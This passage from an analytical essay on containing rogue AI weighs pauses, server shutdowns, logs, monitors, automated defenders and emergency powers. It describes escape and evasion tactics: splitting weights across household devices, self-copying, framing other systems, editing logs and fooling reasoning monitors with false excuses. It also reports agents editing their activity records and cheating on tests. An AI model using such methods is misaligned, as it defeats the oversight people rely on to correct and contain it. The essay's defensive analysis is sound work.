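On Saturday morning the administrator says that she never created the account. This makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't settle whether the agent acted alone. The agent's instructions include a message, apparently from a contractor, asking it to move the data. The message could be genuine, a thief's forgery or something the agent wrote to itself. The agent is already paused, so deleting it now would gain almost nothing and would destroy the memory that might show whether it acted alone. If the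 company needs the machine back, it can save a sealed copy first.

The complete copy abroad is on a server belonging to a small hosting firm that also hosts a clinic's appointment system on it. A program has started running there, but outsiders can't tell whether it is the copied agent. The cloud company should first call the hosting firm, which can look at the program and pause it. Disabling the server from outside would need evidence that the copy was running there and doing harm, and that the hosting firm couldn't or wouldn't stop it. Even then, if that evidence turned out to be wrong, the clinic would lose access to its appointment system for no benefit.

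Suppose that attacks on water companies begin from that server, and that the government there refuses to help. The harm is real, so the water companies can block the traffic at once. But the attackers may only be relaying their traffic through the server, as OpenAI's agents did with other people's machines. Two other machines also received part of the data, and nobody knows where else the finished copy has gone. Bombing the building would make sense only if the attackers were there, blocking had failed and no other copy could continue the attacks, and the evidence so far doesn't establish any of these.

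If the contractor's message was genuine and the administrator had forgotten giving permission, the steps up to revocation would have caused a delay of a few days and called for an apology. Disabling the server would have harmed the contractor and the clinic for no reason.

### Reversible steps and surviving copies

A pause is easier to reverse for a program than for the people who rely on it. An agent that schedules ambulances can resume after an hour, but a patient who needed an ambulance during that hour may not recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns about this greater hazard and recommends deciding beforehand which functions must continue by other means. A pause does little harm where a manual backup exists. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for stockpiling food and hardening power supplies, since leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if people can survive it.

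Pausing an agent also stops it from producing evidence about whether it is dangerous. A boat that hears a siren can show that it is harmless by turning away, but a paused agent cannot respond. Unlike a ship's captain, investigators can copy the suspect into a sealed simulation of its surroundings and let the copy continue, as AISI's researchers did when they replayed the attack on the software maintainer. Good behaviour in the replay is weaker evidence of innocence than an attack is of guilt, because the agent may suspect that it is being tested.

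Copying helps a rogue AI too. If searchers have a 95% chance of finding any given copy, and each search succeeds or fails independently, they have about a 60% chance of finding every copy when there are ten and about an 8% chance when there are fifty. The operation could therefore fail even if every strike hit a correctly identified target. An enemy army can also replace a commander who is killed, but training a new one takes years, while starting another copy of an AI may take minutes.

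Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might plan to survive containment. It could split its weights among thousands of household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when governments appear to be relaxing their restrictions. This is speculative, and Gruetzemacher accepts that a model running this way would be extremely slow. But it shows why responders can't treat an AI's silence as proof that they have contained it. If they literally applied the rule that the authority to use force ends with the threat, they would restore a rogue AI's access as soon as it went silent.

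Status-based targeting is the better comparison, and OpenAI's shutdown of a whole model family resembled it. This comparison gives defenders a reason to contain idle copies too. That reason justifies a pause, but it is much too weak to justify destroying every machine with a copy on it, since the owners may have done nothing wrong.

Hardware limits how much a rogue AI gains by copying itself. A large model needs powerful chips to run at a useful speed, and those chips are easier to find than files. A defender may not need to find every stored copy if it can keep the copies off machines that could run them. Many chip owners would have to cooperate, in countries that may not trust one another.

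### Disguise, logs and recorded reasoning

A rogue AI can hide among ordinary programs, much as insurgents hide among civilians. It can keep its activity below the level that triggers an alarm, and it can imitate the style of another company's model. The law of war forbids soldiers to pretend to be civilians in order to attack, and courts can punish those who do, but an AI has no comparable reason to obey such a rule.

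A rogue AI could also frame an innocent system, such as another company's agent. If the victim asks the company to pause the agent, the company loses an hour, and its logs will probably show that the agent wasn't responsible. If the victim breaks into the company's servers instead, the rogue AI has caused a second attack, this time on an innocent company. A defender can reduce this danger by using evidence that the suspect had no chance to alter, such as a network provider's records or another victim's.

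An operator's logs can work like the transponder signals that identify friendly aircraft. The operator of a suspicious agent could use them to confirm that the agent is its own, is on an approved task and has permission to be where it is. Logs can be better than a transponder because they can include the agent's instructions and everything it has done. As with a transponder, the main weakness is that a missing reply proves little. The operator may be asleep, out of business or unwilling to admit a mistake. A model that someone has downloaded and runs privately may have no operator who answers such questions.

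The comparison with air defence fails when a reply does come. Learning that an aircraft is friendly is normally a reason not to shoot, but learning that an agent belongs to a respectable company doesn't show that it is under control, because a rogue AI usually belongs to somebody. The agents that OpenAI's staff let continue on 27 June were the company's own. A useful reply has to confirm who owns the agent and that the particular action is permitted. An agent with administrator access might also be able to change the logs, so the operator needs to keep them where the agent can't reach them.

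Many AI models leave a written record of their reasoning. This seems to be direct evidence of intent, so hostile intent may be easier to judge in an AI model than in a pilot, whose thoughts an air-defence crew at sea cannot read. But a monitor may accept a false excuse, as one of Anthropic's monitors did.

A model's written admission that it is attacking a real target is stronger evidence than a written excuse, because a false admission is less likely than a false excuse. Writing that the target is simulated may help a model continue, but it would gain little by falsely writing that the target is real and that it will attack anyway. An admission can still mislead, since a model helping to write a crime novel may describe an attack it isn't planning, and an intruder may plant hostile text where a monitor will find it. A defender should check an admission against what the model then did, and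 should never let an excuse outweigh suspicious actions.

### Defenders that act faster than people

An agent can steal credentials and share them within half an hour, so defenders will want AI systems that respond at the same speed. A NATO research group proposed such a system in 2018, a defensive agent that could fight hostile software on military computers when it had no contact with a human controller. It could delete or quarantine programs by itself, but only within its rules of engagement and only on the computer where it was running.

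Restricting a defender to its own computer removes most of the attribution problem, because it has to identify what a program is doing there but not who sent it. If the defender is wrong, it mainly harms the people who chose to install it. The top two rungs of the ladder have neither advantage. An automatic defender that breaks into a stranger's server without authorisation also fits the definition of rogue AI, even if it has good reasons for doing so.

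Two automated defense programs could also start a conflict that nobody wanted. Suppose a hospital's program probes a server that seems to be attacking it. The server belongs to a university, whose own program classifies the probe as an attack and blocks the hospital's addresses. The hospital loses access to its test results, and its program treats the loss as further evidence of an attack. Both programs have responded to real events, but the probe would not have occurred if neither had authority to act outside its own network.

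The need for speed also doesn't justify making an automatic decision permanent. An automatic pause could expire unless a person renewed it, so a false alarm would end on its own. But the expiry would release a real rogue AI if staff failed to respond. Gruetzemacher instead wants circuit breakers to leave systems disconnected if the breaker itself is compromised. This is clearly right for a cybersecurity test, but disconnecting software that controls a power station may be disastrous, and an attacker could cause the disconnection by tampering with the breaker. The default should depend on which failure would do more harm in each setting.

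Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic triggers for shutting down critical infrastructure because a false positive would be so destructive, but considers an exception in case a rogue AI has cut leaders off from the people who control the infrastructure. As with every system that treats silence as hostile, an accident could set off such a trigger. If a solar storm or a severed cable cut leaders off, the operators would switch off a country's electricity while communications were already down.

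### The case for acting early

A newly escaped AI may be weak for only a short time. Gruetzemacher calls this the self-exfiltration window, when a capable system has gained independence but still relies on a few identifiable computers. If it starts with one copy and doubles every hour, it will have more than 50 copies in six hours. With the search odds used earlier, the chance of finding them all would fall from 95% to less than 8%. A pause during the first hour could make a regional internet shutdown the next day unnecessary.

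Early containment can also protect an innocent suspect. If investigators pause a system and save its memory, they can find the innocent explanation. An agent left running may overwrite the evidence or, like AISI's, edit the record of its past activity. A government that has isolated the suspected machines is also under less pressure to bomb them while its experts argue.

This argument supports low rungs much better than high ones. A strike in the first hour would come when defenders have the least evidence. The argument also assumes that the AI is trying to spread. An agent that is only cheating on a test may never copy itself, although defenders won't know that at the time.

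The threat of a shutdown could provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects developers to replace it soon may take larger risks. Strong defences could instead deter a takeover by making it look unlikely to succeed. Both claims assume an AI that plans around its own survival, and Anthropic did not find such planning in its four incidents. The claims are better reasons for keeping detailed triggers secret than for delaying a pause.

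### Emergency powers and wrong accusations

An official with the power to stop any AI on suspicion could abuse it, citing secret evidence of danger to shut down a critic's software, punish a company that refused a contract, or help that company's competitor. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, objects to the sweeping power the bill would give the government and warns of serious harm to competition and security.

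The American government has already used other powers against an AI developer. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The ruling shows that a court may reject the executive's case against an AI company, though the blacklisting was not a shutdown order. Hashim thinks this experience explains why Anthropic's draft bill makes the government prove so much. Anthropic would naturally fear government abuse more than most companies, and it would also gain commercially if its models were hard to block.

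One answer is to require stricter review for more severe actions. An official could order an immediate pause on modest evidence, provided the order expired within days unless a court renewed it. Anything that destroyed a model or damaged a third party's property would need approval first. Geoffrey Corn's scale for targeting, borrowed from American policing, follows the same principle. The weakness is that repeated short orders can amount to a ban, so a court would have to consider their total length.

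A shutdown mechanism also gives attackers a target. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose a bill that would force companies to build one into their systems. An intruder who triggered it could stop every service that ran on the model. In the kind of emergency that they say inspired the bill, the AI has already changed the passwords on its own servers, so a switch that depended on those servers would fail. These are strong objections to one remote switch for everything, but they apply much less to a company's ability to pause its own jobs or to a breaker that someone has to pull by hand.

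The worst mistake would be to attack the wrong country. RAND's players said they would treat the Los Angeles attack as an act of war if China had carried it out, but in the scenario China was not responsible. China would have seen an American attack as unprovoked and could have responded with force. The two governments would then have been fighting each other while the AI agents spread, when they needed to cooperate to stop them. Using a nuclear explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse would be especially dangerous, because another nuclear power might mistake the launch for the start of an attack on itself.

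A government that had launched a cyberattack could exploit this fear by blaming a rogue AI. The victim can't simply accept that excuse, but it can ask for evidence. A government whose system has escaped could share logs, identify the model and shut down its own copies, all of which would work against an attacker that wanted the operation to continue. Refusing would be weaker evidence of guilt than cooperating would be of innocence, because the logs might also reveal military secrets or an embarrassing failure. An innocent government may also have no logs to share if the AI never ran on its machines.
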